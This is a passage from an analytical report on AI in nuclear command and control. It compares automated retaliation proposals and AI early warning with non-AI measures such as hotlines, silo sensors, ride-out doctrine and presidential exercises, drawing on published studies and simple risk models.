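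Podvig describes Perimeter as one of several backup channels for an order to retaliate. After the leadership's preliminary command, a reserve command post could give that order once it had confirmed the explosions and the loss of the leadership. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed making this step automatic during a period of tension and telling the adversary so. According to Podvig, the idea did not win enough support and the system never operated that way, so a person would still have had to assess the situation.

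Both accounts describe the rockets and similar launch conditions, but they differ on whether the people at the command post had a real choice. Podvig's account is probably more reliable, because he can cite Soviet documents that discuss the automatic mode and its rejection. But a crew in a bunker with a checklist, no contact with Moscow and explosions overhead might not have exercised much judgement.

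Perimeter could in principle have made nuclear war less likely, because Soviet leaders who expected retaliation even if they died had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The United States pursued the same goal with less machinery, by authorising some commanders to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair dates such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s. Like Perimeter, they made retaliation more certain but gave more people the power to start it.

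### Proposals for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons may leave a president too little time to respond. They quoted an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could hit its target six minutes after launch. They then discussed three options that do not depend on AI:

- The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains.
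- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent.
- It could place missiles close enough to its rivals to put them under the same time pressure, in the hope that they would then negotiate.

Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved and order the launch. Their list is useful because few advocates of AI in nuclear command discuss alternatives. But Lowther and McGiffin did not estimate how well any of the four options would work, and they wrote that the choice between them was not their primary concern.

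*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) adds details to the proposal. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system in manual mode would show the president the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. A president could switch it to automatic in a crisis and warn the adversary. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

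This proposal goes further than Perimeter, which responded only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The American system could respond to weapons still in the air, so a convincing false alarm could start a war. Requiring several algorithms to agree would reduce that danger, but not by much if they all received the same false data. Lowther and McGiffin say the system would not give AI the authority to decide, but this is hard to reconcile with the automatic mode, in which software determines which of the president's scenarios an attack most resembles. The most useful part of their plan may be the president's preparation, which requires no AI.

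O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes that warning time has shrunk so much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle can evade defences, but on a long route it is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so gives leaders more time. The Poseidon torpedo could threaten ports but not the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. O'Brien accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but notes that they were also a danger during the Cold War, when the government responded by dispersing its leaders among several sites.

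O'Brien also doubts that software could cope with deception and damage. An adversary would try to feed American sensors false data before a war and would attack many of them once it began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go at championship level, but such a program always has the exact position of every piece. AI has improved greatly since 2019, which weakens any argument that software is not capable enough, but even a much better model cannot recover data from a destroyed sensor.

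### Experiments on automated threats

Lowther and McGiffin want automation to deter an attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether it could also help an aggressor. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, he keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack.

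The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and whether Britain should take part in crossing it. In the first study, each member of the public read one version, chosen at random. The second study was similar but left out a sentence saying that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision, so the two versions differed less. In the third, Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, report how the automated threat compared with the one under Putin's control:

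| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
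| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Automation made people more willing to back down in two of the three samples, but the effect was modest. MPs' answers moved by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. In the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of the public still supported crossing Putin's line.

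The MPs' answers also fit the theory poorly. In theory, an automated threat works because people find it more believable, but the MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer made the decision, since nobody can bargain with it. They also suggest that MPs may have thought voters would accept automation as a reason for backing down. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results and have not tested them.

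A real government would also lack the certainty that the scenario provides. Its intelligence agencies might be unable to tell whether Russia had switched on such a system or was only claiming to have done so, which would make the threat somewhat less credible.

In their August 2026 article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz apply these findings to policy. They describe Perimeter as defensive, because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation, and warn that a state could use similar automation to protect a conquest by threatening anyone who intervenes. They summarise the experiments as showing that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". The public did find the threats more credible, but the MPs, whose views would matter more in a crisis, did not.

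A more effective threat can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO intervenes in 60 out of 100 such crises when Putin controls the decision, and that he carries out his threat in 5 per cent of those 60, resulting in three nuclear attacks. Now suppose that automation frightens NATO into intervening only 20 times, but the machine fires in 90 per cent of those cases. There are then 18 nuclear attacks, not counting any launches on a false alarm. Automation would reduce the total only if NATO intervened in three crises or fewer. Similarly, a purely defensive automated system reduces the total only if it prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes by mistake.

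### How defensive measures look to a rival

When a government makes its forces more secure, its rival mostly sees the equipment and not the reason for it. According to Podvig, Soviet strategic forces in the 1970s had no mission except retaliation, yet the United States interpreted their modernisation as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. He doubts that explaining Soviet procedures to the United States would have helped.

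Stronger communications could raise the same suspicion among rivals. Links that let a president wait for an attack to land would also help a president who wanted to strike first and then keep control of the war. Blair criticised a directive that Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 for assuming that the United States could fight and win a protracted nuclear war. A Soviet planner who knew of the directive could reasonably have regarded better American links as preparation for such a war.

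AI makes a state's intentions harder to judge because satellite images don't show what software does. A program that analyses ocean data might be used to protect its owner's submarines or to find a rival's. The rival's military planners have good reason to assume the worst, because underestimating the program might lose their country its deterrent, while overestimating it wastes money and adds to the tension. If they respond by putting missiles on higher alert, the state that owns the program feels less safe than before, a problem political scientists call a security dilemma.

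Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that rivals may also mean different things by deterrence. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" means a continuous effort, in peace and war, to influence an adversary by military and non-military means. Western software built on the idea of deterrence as a threat held in reserve might correctly detect a Russian move but misclassify a warning as the start of an attack. Zatsepina expects AI to cause more suspicion than reassurance while relations are this bad. The argument is conceptual and does not cover what AI Russia uses in its nuclear forces, so it does not show how likely this danger is.

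### Protecting retaliation without AI

States have protected their ability to retaliate for decades without AI. The main methods protect different things and have different weaknesses:

| Measure | What it protects | Main weakness | What a rival might fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant and hardened links | The order | One attack may disable several links | Preparation for a long nuclear war |
| Mobile command posts | The people who give the order | They have to get away in time | Leaders dispersing before a first strike |
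| Submarines at sea | The weapons | They are hard to contact | An attack from close range |
| Crisis hotlines | Each side's understanding of the other | The other side may not answer or tell the truth | Deception |

The Soviet Union combined its hardened silos with backup command centres and many communication channels. Only a small part of its force had to survive an attack, and a state in that position can tolerate more uncertainty about a rival's tracking software.

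O'Brien suggests protecting the president by restoring in-flight refuelling to the next Air Force One, which would give extra hours in the air to decide. An automated system would not need a living president, but it would have to judge within minutes whether an attack is real.

O'Brien also mentions letters of last resort, which British prime ministers write by hand for each submarine that carries nuclear missiles. The commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government at home. Like Lowther and McGiffin's plan, the letters rely on a decision the leader made in advance. But the commander can take days to establish what has happened, and a false alarm would pass long before anyone opened the letter. However, the crew must be physically able to fire without a new code from home, which makes an unauthorised launch easier.

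The case for AI is stronger when the threat is jamming. A crew cannot retune a radio as fast as a good jammer changes its signal, and a spare link does not help if the jammer covers it too. A government should still compare adaptive software with simpler options, such as a buried cable that jammers cannot reach.

Hotlines can reduce a state's fear of an attack, though they do not protect its weapons from one. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried text instead of speech so that translators could work carefully. A hotline helps only if the other side answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing declined. AI could translate messages faster, but that would not have addressed China's refusal to talk.

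Horowitz also proposes an agreement on accidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States would tell each other when they deployed such systems, so that a malfunction would look less like an attack. He judges that the original agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and the software that steers a ship is much harder to observe than the ship itself.

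He also suggests that states agree to keep a human in the loop for any nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that states have not agreed on what that phrase means and have no way to hold one another to it. Horowitz expects the states least sure they could retaliate to be the least willing to sign. More survivable submarines or command posts might therefore do more to persuade those states than a better-worded agreement would.

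## Comparisons already made and what they left out

Some researchers have compared ways to make a hasty or mistaken nuclear launch less likely, and others have assessed AI in nuclear command. No public study seems to have judged an AI system and a non-AI measure on the same criteria. If such a comparison exists, it could easily be secret. The Pentagon compares options before it buys major weapons. Officials completed an "analysis of alternatives" in 2014 before deciding to replace the Minuteman, according to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of silo-based missiles. They may have done the same for software in nuclear command without publishing it.

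Whoever commissions a comparison decides which options it can include. The Carnegie team could compare versions of the future missile force, but its task did not cover considering a change in nuclear strategy or a force without silo-based missiles.

### Ways to give a president more time

In 2018 the House of Representatives wanted a study of reducing the role of launch under attack in American nuclear planning. After negotiations with the Senate, Congress asked instead for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon. Their study is probably the closest official precedent, because it covers equipment, procedures, training and doctrine together.

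The team interviewed 33 specialists, refined its ideas at a workshop and tested them in two table-top exercises, in which participants talk through a fictional crisis. It judged each idea by its cost, its feasibility, how much it would relieve time pressure, and whether it would help or harm other American policy goals. The public text does not mention AI, so the last column here is an inference.

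| Option | Judgement of Chambers and colleagues | Where AI might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare advisers and improve procedures | Most benefit at the lowest cost | Hardly needed |
| Make forces and communications harder to destroy | A priority | Routing messages around damage |
| Notice preparations for an attack, and assess the damage after one | Worth upgrading; more promising than faster missile warning | Searching intelligence and combining reports |
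| Show the president a visual display of the crisis | Could free up time if the data are reliable | Summarising and updating the display |
| Detect missiles sooner | Seconds or minutes gained, often at high cost | Classifying sensor data |
| Give up prompt launch | Too risky under present conditions | None |

Chambers and colleagues judged that faster missile detection would gain little, which counts against the claim that AI will give leaders much more time. They therefore suggested that the government could put preventing false alarms first, by protecting the warning system from cyberattack and keeping its data sources independent. They made an exception for a missile aimed at Washington, since a few more minutes might let the president escape.

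Chambers and colleagues were more hopeful about detecting an attack before launch, from signs such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. American analysts watched Soviet forces closely for such signs during the Cold War, but this skill has since declined. Software that compares current movements with years of routine ones seems well suited to the job and might give hours or days of warning instead of minutes. Chambers and colleagues thought a false positive at this stage would do limited harm because it would lead only to planning. The KGB's search for signs of an attack in the early 1980s gives some reason for doubt. A government that keeps preparing for an attack may come to expect one, and its rival may notice the preparations.

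Most senior advisers have hardly practised for a nuclear decision, so Chambers and colleagues' first choice was to hold yearly exercises and produce a handbook for crises with each nuclear-armed rival. This was cheaper than either of the other two options. If the president would not take part in the exercises, a former elected official or a close confidant could play the president's role.

They rejected giving up prompt launch partly because of the familiar worry about a race to restore alert. They added that crews who no longer had to be ready every day would lose some of their skill. They also saw little evidence that Russia or China fears an American first strike, because both keep most of their mobile nuclear forces in garrison or in port. This last argument applies to peacetime, but a mistaken launch is more likely in a crisis, when either country might be much more afraid.

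Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. The public version doesn't estimate how many minutes each option would gain. The team interviewed retired heads of US Strategic Command and many current and former officials. They recommended that later research include more intelligence officers and former political leaders.

The choice of criteria probably influenced the results more than the choice of interviewees. Chambers and colleagues counted it as a failure if a president ordered a strike by mistake or was unable to order a useful one in time. Some of the useful strikes they had in mind would destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could fire them. An AI system that made such strikes quicker to plan could therefore do well on their criteria, even though it would give the enemy a reason to fire sooner. None of the three criteria directly covers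 how safe a rival feels, so the method would need a fourth to measure stability.

### RAND's ten options of 2003

RAND, an American research organisation, had studied accidental and unauthorised launches 16 years earlier in *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), by David Mosher and three colleagues. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's announcement of the report, *Nunn and Turner Urge Presidents Bush and Putin to Address Nuclear Dangers*, they blamed a combination of three things. The United States and Russia could strike each other within minutes, Russia's surviving forces and warning system were in steep decline, and American weapons were good enough to exploit this.

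At a seminar on the report, Mosher and his co-author Lowell Schwartz described how weak Russia had become. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, perhaps only 20 to 200 Russian warheads would have survived an attack. Russia's one satellite assigned to North America could see the American missile fields only a quarter of the time.

Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a briefing on the findings, distinguished three ways a launch could happen. A rogue commander or terrorist might launch without authority, a missile might go off through an accident or malfunction, or leaders might launch deliberately because of wrong information. Better warning, with or without AI, helps only with wrong information. RAND's ten options covered a wider range of dangers:

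- To improve Russia's information, the United States could help repair its radars or satellites, or the two countries could put sensors outside each other's missile silos.
- To make Russia feel safer, the United States could keep its missile submarines and attack submarines away from Russia, or take the very accurate W-88 warheads off its submarine missiles.
- To slow down a launch, it could immediately stand down the weapons due for elimination under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, or reduce the readiness of 150 silo-based missiles or of all its nuclear forces.
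- To limit the harm from a launch that had already happened, it could fit weapons with a device to destroy them in flight, or build limited missile defences.

Mosher says the team applied one consistent set of criteria to all ten options, but the briefing neither lists the criteria nor gives any scores. It ranks the options only by when to carry them out. Within a year, the United States would stand down the treaty weapons, pull back both kinds of submarine and lower the readiness of a third of its silo-based missiles, without waiting for Russia. Silo sensors and the removal of the W-88s would follow in two or three years, and missile defences and the destruct devices in five to seven. Low readiness for all nuclear forces was one possible end point, many years later.

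A timetable does not show which option is best, because a better measure may take longer to build. The silo sensors came in the second phase, yet Mosher singled them out at the seminar as especially promising. Sensors around each silo would detect heat, noise or movement and send the data by landline and satellite to a centre in the other country. If a warning satellite reported a launch, officers there could check whether any missiles had left the silos. Mosher expected the system to be inexpensive and hard to disable.

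Silo sensors would be a direct alternative to AI that screens satellite data, since both are meant to prevent a launch on a false alarm. The sensors have the advantage of collecting new, independent evidence. In 1983 they could have shown Soviet officers that no missiles had left the American silos, if the officers trusted the instruments. But they would not detect a launch from a submarine. Mosher also accepted that it might take years for the two countries to trust each other enough to allow access to their missile fields, whereas a government can install a classifier on its own satellites without another country's consent.

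RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses gave opposite advice about taking some silo-based missiles off alert. RAND was writing in 2003, when relations with Russia were improving, and the Institute in 2019, when they were poor. Their priorities also differed. Mosher, at RAND, thought that American policy favoured deterrence too much over safety, while Chambers and colleagues at the Institute wanted to strengthen deterrence. Karas, of Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, set out several criteria for a stable de-alerting arrangement and found that no measure convincingly met them, although some had promise.

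Evaluators who agreed on what the AI could do could still reach different conclusions about whether it was better than de-alerting, depending on how much weight they gave to deterrence. Davis (2011), in *Structuring Analysis to Support Future Decisions about Nuclear Forces and Postures*, recommended judging options on five separate objectives, including strategic stability and crisis stability. Separate judgements would at least make it easier to see which objective had decided the result. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, favoured giving more weight to control and to avoiding accidents and ill-informed use as the United States modernises nuclear command.

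### What the National Academies found in government

In the defence act for 2020, Congress also commissioned the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study how the government assesses the risk of nuclear war. The first part of the study, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviews the available methods but does not estimate the risk.

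The committee identified seven paths to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (in which a third party provokes the war), accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. These can overlap, and leaving some out underestimates the total risk. AI that filters false alarms mainly addresses the misinformed path, while AI that tracks a rival's launchers could make the preemptive path more likely.

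There is so little direct evidence about nuclear war that analysts have to rely heavily on experts, who have their own biases, and on assumptions about adversaries, who adapt to what the United States does. The committee doubted that an estimate of the overall risk would help policymakers much. It was more positive about comparing options, because an analyst may be able to judge which of two measures reduces risk more without knowing the total.

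For the second part of the National Academies' study, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the committee spent seven months in classified meetings asking who in government does this kind of risk analysis. It found many analyses of narrow questions, such as a particular threat or budget, but few of the overall risk.

One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command for assessing the "risk of strategic deterrence failure". Analysts update it every day for each nuclear-armed adversary, and the commander sends a weekly summary to the defence secretary. Officials also briefed the president on it at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine. The tool is qualitative, and Pentagon requirements exclude new technologies such as AI from its scope. They also exclude inadvertent or accidental launches, the danger that AI in early warning is supposed to reduce.

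Many officials instead told the committee that leaders read the intelligence and use their judgement, or that they plan for the worst or most likely case. But intelligence reports give leaders only part of what they need. The National Academies explain that American intelligence agencies do not analyse how adversaries' choices interact with American plans, in order to keep within long-standing oversight rules. An official who wanted to know how China would react to AI in American nuclear command would therefore need another source.

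The Pentagon's models of the consequences of nuclear war also leave out most of the social, economic and political damage, concentrating instead on immediate effects that matter to military operations. An analyst who used them to calculate the benefit of preventing a war would undervalue every preventive measure, whether it was software or a change of doctrine. The error would be largest for measures that are expensive but effective.

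The committee's access makes its findings some of the best public evidence about classified work. However, it was not looking for comparisons of AI with other measures, and its list of methods was not exhaustive. Some officials had never heard of the tools the committee found in other departments, or had dismissed them. One office could therefore have a useful comparison that the people buying AI in another office do not know about.

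The National Academies also set out principles for good risk analysis. Analysts should begin with the decision officials have to make, then look for "creative, practical alternatives" and keep looking for better ones. An assessment limited to different versions of an AI system does not meet this standard. Analysts should also account for dependencies, such as whether making the United States less vulnerable would change what its adversaries do.

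### A mistaken launch as a chain of events

In the RAND report *False alarms, true dangers*, Barrett (2016) observed that the United States did not seem to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent war with Russia. Barrett examined this risk with simple fault trees, diagrams that start with a disaster and work backwards through the events that could cause it. If two events must both happen, the analyst multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first. If either is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, as long as these are small and the events rarely happen together.

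According to the RAND report, Barrett considered three routes to an inadvertent launch. Early-warning systems in either country could produce a false alarm, Russian leaders could launch because of a conflict near their borders, or Russia's Dead Hand system (also called Perimeter) could wrongly indicate a nuclear attack. Tension between the two countries affects all three.

A simplified model of the false-alarm route shows how to enter AI or a new doctrine. The annual risk of a mistaken launch is roughly

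*a* × [(1 − *t*) × *c* + *t* × *k*]

where *a* is the number of false alarms a year that reach a leader, *t* is the share of time spent in a severe crisis, *c* is the chance that a leader launches on such an alarm in calm times, and *k* is the same chance in a crisis. The following figures are invented, with one alarm reaching a leader every ten years at present and a crisis 5 per cent of the time.

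| Case | Alarms a year | Launch chance, calm | Launch chance, crisis | Mistaken launches per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 0.1 | 0.1% | 5% | 345 |
| AI halves the alarms, and leaders react as before | 0.05 | 0.1% | 5% | 173 |
| AI halves the alarms, but leaders trust the rest more | 0.05 | 0.1% | 12% | 348 |
| Ride-out cuts the launch chances by 90% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 35 |
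| Ride-out, and AI halves the alarms | 0.05 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 17 |

Crises take up one-twentieth of the time in the present system but account for over 70 per cent of the risk. AI that halves the number of false alarms halves the risk, as long as leaders treat the remaining alarms as they did before. They might not, because an alarm that has passed a good filter is more convincing. If the chance of launching in response to an alarm during a crisis rises from 5 to 12 per cent, the benefit disappears. A test of the software on past sensor data would measure the fall in false alarms but not any change in leaders' behaviour.

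The ride-out figures depend on leaders nearly always following the policy, and they cover only launches on false alarms. Someone who thinks the policy invites attack would add a branch for deliberate war. In this example, ride-out prevents 310 mistaken launches per million years, so it would cause more wars than it prevented if it led to more than 310 extra deliberate attacks in the same period. Advocates and opponents of ride-out disagree mainly about how many extra attacks it would cause, and neither side has a good way to measure that.

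The annual risk that a false alarm leads to a launch is extremely uncertain. Suppose that a false alarm reaches a leader between once in 50 years and once in two years, and that crises take up 1 to 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each of these alarms has a 0.01 to 0.5 per cent chance of leading to a launch in calm times and a 0.5 to 20 per cent chance in a crisis. The annual risk then ranges from about 3 in a million to over 1 in 100, a roughly 4,000-fold difference. Halving the number of false alarms halves the risk at both ends of this range if nothing else changes. This supports the National Academies' view that comparing options is easier than estimating the total risk, but the comparison still depends on how leaders would react.

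American AI can directly affect only part of the risk in Barrett's model, because Russia launches in two of the three routes and might do so in the first. If AI made Russian launchers easier to find, it could increase the risk of a Russian launch even while American officers recorded fewer false alarms. Barrett concentrated on the risk of a Russian launch and recommended measures that involve no AI, such as visibly adjusting American forces so that they pose less threat to Russia's ability to retaliate, and trying to make Russia less likely to activate the Dead Hand. The danger from the Dead Hand may be smaller than Barrett's model suggests if Podvig is right that a person would still have to assess the situation.

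### Assessments of AI in nuclear command

Hruby and Miller considered benefits as well as risks, and judged separately how each use of AI would affect stability. They thought AI for communications and decision support would carry relatively low risk and would probably be stabilising, although both uses needed more research. They rejected automated retaliation as highly risky and favoured a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology was proven.

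They compare one use of AI with another and do not set out to compare AI with non-AI measures. They start from the view that the use of AI in nuclear-weapon systems "appears inevitable". On that assumption it makes sense to look for the safest uses, but a government that still has a choice also needs to know whether it could do without AI in these systems.

Hruby and Miller view decision support favourably, but specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop put it among the most worrying uses. Timing may partly explain the difference, since Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT made fluent but false answers a familiar problem.

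Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, concentrated on risks, particularly those that arise when an adversary attacks or deceives the AI, which they thought earlier research had neglected. An attacker could corrupt the data, for instance, and leave leaders either unable to decide or more likely to escalate by mistake. The US State Department sponsored their project at the Institute for Security and Technology.

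In a table-top exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues, players had more confidence in advice from people than in advice from machines. This compares AI with a non-AI alternative, but it measures the players' trust rather than the quality of their decisions. They could have been right to prefer the human advisers, or they could have rejected better advice because it came from software. The researchers could not tell whether greater familiarity with AI would change this preference. They found that policymakers knew too little about the technology to identify ways of evaluating it.

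The project proposed four kinds of confidence-building measure. States could renounce or limit certain uses of AI, agree on standards, train officials, or improve hotlines and other crisis communications. Wehsener and colleagues presented these as ways to manage the risks of AI, but a better hotline would also help a government that used no AI, so it should count in a comparison as a separate option as well as a safeguard. They also called for exercises to clarify the benefits and drawbacks of AI in nuclear command, because many claims about it are abstract.

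The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* contains the most detailed proposal for testing. It mentions benefits, such as more time for decision-makers, but the tests would cover only AI's risks. Evaluators would measure how often a model produces made-up information when given data like those it would process in service. They would watch people use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. Specialists would also stage attacks on the whole system, including its operators, to see what fails.

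These tests are stricter than a promise to keep a human in the loop because they test the officer and the software together, but they do not compare the software with a non-AI alternative. If tired officers made mistakes with the software, evaluators would not know whether the same officers would have made fewer with a simpler display or with a colleague checking their work.

The memo would also add two more Pentagon offices to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves trade-offs in the American arsenal: DARPA, which develops advanced technology, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Both could tell the council a great deal about how AI fails, but neither has much reason to point out that training or a new procedure might work instead of AI.

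## Measures and designs for a fair comparison

Comparing AI with a new radar or a change of launch doctrine requires measures that apply equally to all three. The American military already measures parts of its nuclear command system, but the public information mostly concerns whether a launch order would get through, which is only the "always" half of always/never.

### What US Strategic Command measures

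US Strategic Command's instruction SI 526-01, from June 2020, sets rules for how the armed services test nuclear weapon systems and report the results. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a partly redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the institute's director, Hayes (2026), explains what the services have to measure.

Each service estimates the reliability of its "command and control procedures", which is the probability that a crew receives a valid launch order and does everything needed to commit its weapon within the time limit. This covers the process from the transmission of the message to the weapon's release, including decoding the order, checking that it is authentic and unlocking the weapon.

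The Airborne Launch Control System lets officers in an aircraft launch silo-based missiles, as a backup to the crews underground. The Air Force tests the radio link between aircraft and silos in exercises known as Giant Ball, and grades the link on its connection rate over the past year. A rate of 99 per cent earns a green grade, and anything below 96 per cent is red. These grades do not cover the rest of nuclear command.

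Planners also calculate the probability that a weapon will arrive at its target. They multiply the chances that it survives until launch, works properly, gets through enemy defences and clears the terrain. They leave out the reliability of command procedures, which the services report separately to identify problems and trends. In Hayes's example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving an order and acting on it, so the chance of a successful launch is only 76.5 per cent. Hayes fears that incomplete figures could make a president too confident of controlling a nuclear war, and so readier to use nuclear weapons. That is possible, but it would be hard to show that such figures have ever influenced a president.

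The emphasis on getting orders through matters more for a comparison of AI with its alternatives. If a president ordered a strike because of a false alarm and every crew carried it out, command procedures would score 100 per cent. AI that rerouted messages around a jammer could raise the score, while a new sensor that prevented the false alarm would not affect it. The Pentagon has separate safety rules against accidental and unauthorised launches, so one document on weapon testing doesn't show that it neglects the "never" half. But those rules are little help in the false-alarm case, because the president's order is genuine and the codes and locks should let it through.

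The scores also come from peacetime. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, but that he could not really explain why the system was so reliable. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis in which Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, argued that no single probability could describe wartime communications, because links would fail and recover from hour to hour as stations came under attack, aircraft moved out of range and generators ran out of fuel.

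Outsiders can't judge how certain the peacetime scores are because Strategic Command redacted the required number of tests and the confidence levels. The 2020 instruction has no measures for the ways AI fails, though Strategic Command may have revised it since.

### Six measures and their flaws

A fuller set of measures would cover warning, decisions and rivals as well as the delivery of orders:

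| Measure | What evaluators would record | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching leaders | False warnings a year that get as far as the president or a stand-in | Too rare to show a change within decades |
| Missed attacks | Share of simulated attacks that the system reports late or not at all | The simulations may not resemble a real attack |
| Deliberation time | Minutes between the briefing and the last moment for an order | Leaders may not use the extra minutes |
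| Message delivery under attack | Share of orders that reach crews as links fail | A mistaken order counts as a success |
| Decision quality in exercises | How well players' choices fit the evidence and their aims | Players know that nobody will die |
| Rivals' perceptions | How likely a rival thinks a first strike is | Only the rival knows, and it may mislead |

Evaluators who use only one of these measures can favor the wrong change. Switching off the warning system would end false alarms, for example, so evaluators need to count missed attacks as well. They should also hold the standard of evidence fixed when they measure deliberation time.

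Carter's point about communications suggests measuring message delivery at several times after the first explosion, such as ten minutes, six hours and two days. These measurements matter for a state that plans to ride out an attack, whereas one that plans to launch on warning depends on its links before the first explosion. Evaluators should also test whether an order to stop gets through, because a system that delivers only launch orders would make a war harder to end.

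Decision quality is the least developed measure. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, calls for the Pentagon to measure decision quality and escalation control, and to put less weight on how well equipment performs. This would help, but Annett also wants to measure how well a commander shapes an adversary's behaviour, partly by narrowing its choices. A nuclear-armed adversary with fewer choices may be more frightened, so a tool could do well on Annett's measure and still make war more likely.

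What counts as a good decision also depends on doctrine. Suppose players receive a real warning and decide to wait. A strict scorer would mark this as a failure if their plans rely on firing silo-based missiles before impact, but waiting is correct under a ride-out doctrine. To compare the two doctrines, evaluators need outcomes that don't favour either, such as whether a war began that neither side wanted and whether the country could still retaliate afterwards.

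The same tool may help at one stage of a conflict and do harm at another. *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) offers a grid for recording these differences. Its rows are five decisions, from sending a nuclear signal to escalating to all-out war. Its columns include a leader's ability to assess the situation, to deliberate and to manage forces, and evaluators mark each box with a plus or a minus. Durkalec and colleagues designed the grid for new technologies used in combination, but evaluators could fill it in just as easily for a hotline or a new doctrine. Because a plus does not show the size of a benefit, the grid is better for finding effects that a study has overlooked than for choosing between options.

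Rivals may also react to software outside nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an AI system authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the other side also used those satellites for its nuclear forces, it could interpret their loss as preparation for a nuclear strike. A study limited to nuclear command systems would miss this risk.

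### An index of first-strike stability

Researchers have managed to put a number on one cause of rivals' fear, namely how much each side would gain by going first. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler introduced their index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), and Kent explained it again in a memoir that RAND published in 2008. They first calculated what a nuclear war would cost each side:

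*C* = *D*(own) + 0.3 × (1 − *D*(rival))

Here *D* is the share of a country's people, industry, leadership and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts whatever the rival has left as a disadvantage too. Kent weighted this term at 0.3 because he assumed that a government cares more about its own losses, but other users can choose a different weight.

The index combines the cost of striking first, *C*₁, with the cost of striking second, *C*₂:

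Index = (*C*₁/*C*₂ for the United States) × (*C*₁/*C*₂ for the Soviet Union)

Each ratio corresponds to *F*/*S* in the simple first-strike model at the start, except that the costs now include the rival's survival. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first, and an index of 0 means that at least one side could avoid all cost by doing so.

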